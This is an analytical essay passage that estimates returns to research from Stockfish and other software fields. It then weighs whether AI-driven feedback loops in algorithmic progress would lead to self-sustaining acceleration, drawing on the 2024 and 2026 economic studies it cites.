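Chess also provides a direct estimate of r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used the history of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. It measured input by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers completed each day on their shared testing platform, and output by the compute that better algorithms save at a given level of play. It converted Elo gains into compute savings with a scaling law from the Stockfish project, which works out to 99 Elo points per doubling of compute.

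They then fitted a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × effort^λ / efficiency^δ

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, δ measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, and r is the ratio λ/δ. For Stockfish, λ was 0.39, δ was 0.48 and r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The best estimate of r is just below 1, the threshold for acceleration, but the data don't exclude 1.

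If a chess program could do its own research, so that research effort grew in proportion to efficiency, its growth would follow the power-law version of Felten's equation with β = 1 + 0.39 − 0.48, or about 0.92. Efficiency would then grow roughly as the twelfth power of time. It would grow as t^2.4 if we took β from the historical slope, and as T × log(T) if we used Elo. All three growth laws come from computer chess, but only the twelfth-power law is based on data about how much research the improvements took.

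The estimate of r still depends on the compute-to-Elo slope, which is used to convert rating points into compute. A flatter slope raises r because each Elo point gained from better algorithms then replaces more compute. At 70 points per doubling instead of 99, the same Stockfish data would give an r of about 1.2. Flat curves therefore raise the measured returns to chess research, even though sceptics cite them as evidence of diminishing returns.

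Erdil and colleagues warn that the result could change with a different model or better controls. For example, developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case progress would increase testing as well as result from it. A simpler method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%), gives a very different r of 2.4. This method works only when both have settled into steady growth.

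The analysis had much less data for other kinds of software. For each field, it combined one estimate of overall progress with the number of researchers publishing in that field.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning to play from less data | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
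| Solving logic puzzles (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The chess range is calculated from the standard error. Only the range for logic puzzles lies entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues based that estimate on a rough claim that algorithms in the field had improved at least as much as hardware, which they converted into a doubling time of two years.

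Forethought gave the most weight to image recognition because it is the closest of these fields to modern AI. It then raised its estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4, because these figures omit new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It later lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because automated researchers on fixed hardware would lack the growing computing power that past researchers had for experiments. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range allows both acceleration and a slowdown.

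### The feedback loop in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research for economists to attempt a more direct calculation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, defined self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

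- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues set the elasticity of algorithms to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points when effective compute grows tenfold. With these values, progress accelerates only if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15%.

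For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Claude had gained 16 index points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They therefore concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appeared to be strengthening.

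The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, and faster coding does not speed up every part of research. But the 9% is an average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last nine, the recent return would be right at the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The next table shows the threshold across the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, with their other values unchanged.

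| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 7% |

With tenfold annual progress, a 9% return would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research by dividing one growth rate by another, the same shortcut that overstated r threefold for Stockfish. If it overstated the return as much here, the threshold would be about 46%. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

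Felten and his critics could use different scales, Elo-like or odds-like, and still agree on whether progress will accelerate, provided they measured the whole feedback loop. Suppose someone squares the capability measure. Each 1% improvement in algorithms now raises measured capability by twice the percentage it did before, but each 1% increase in measured capability raises research effort by half as much, so the product of the two effects stays the same.

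A compute-to-Elo slope measures only how much capability increases with better algorithms or more compute. It doesn't measure how much research a more capable system can do, or how much harder the next improvement will be to find. The Epoch index is log-linear in compute, like a chess rating, and in the model progress can either fizzle out or accelerate under that same log-linear relationship.

The rest of the model gives sceptics of fast self-improvement better arguments than the chess curve does. AI may improve only part of the training process. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles, and the other step then limits progress. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only with more training compute, so a company that stopped adding hardware would eventually stop benefiting from them. In either case,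 progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

The 15% threshold leaves out a financial feedback loop. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which in turn produce more capable AI. Including this loop makes acceleration easier to reach, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to work more slowly than better algorithms do. They have not yet estimated its strength.
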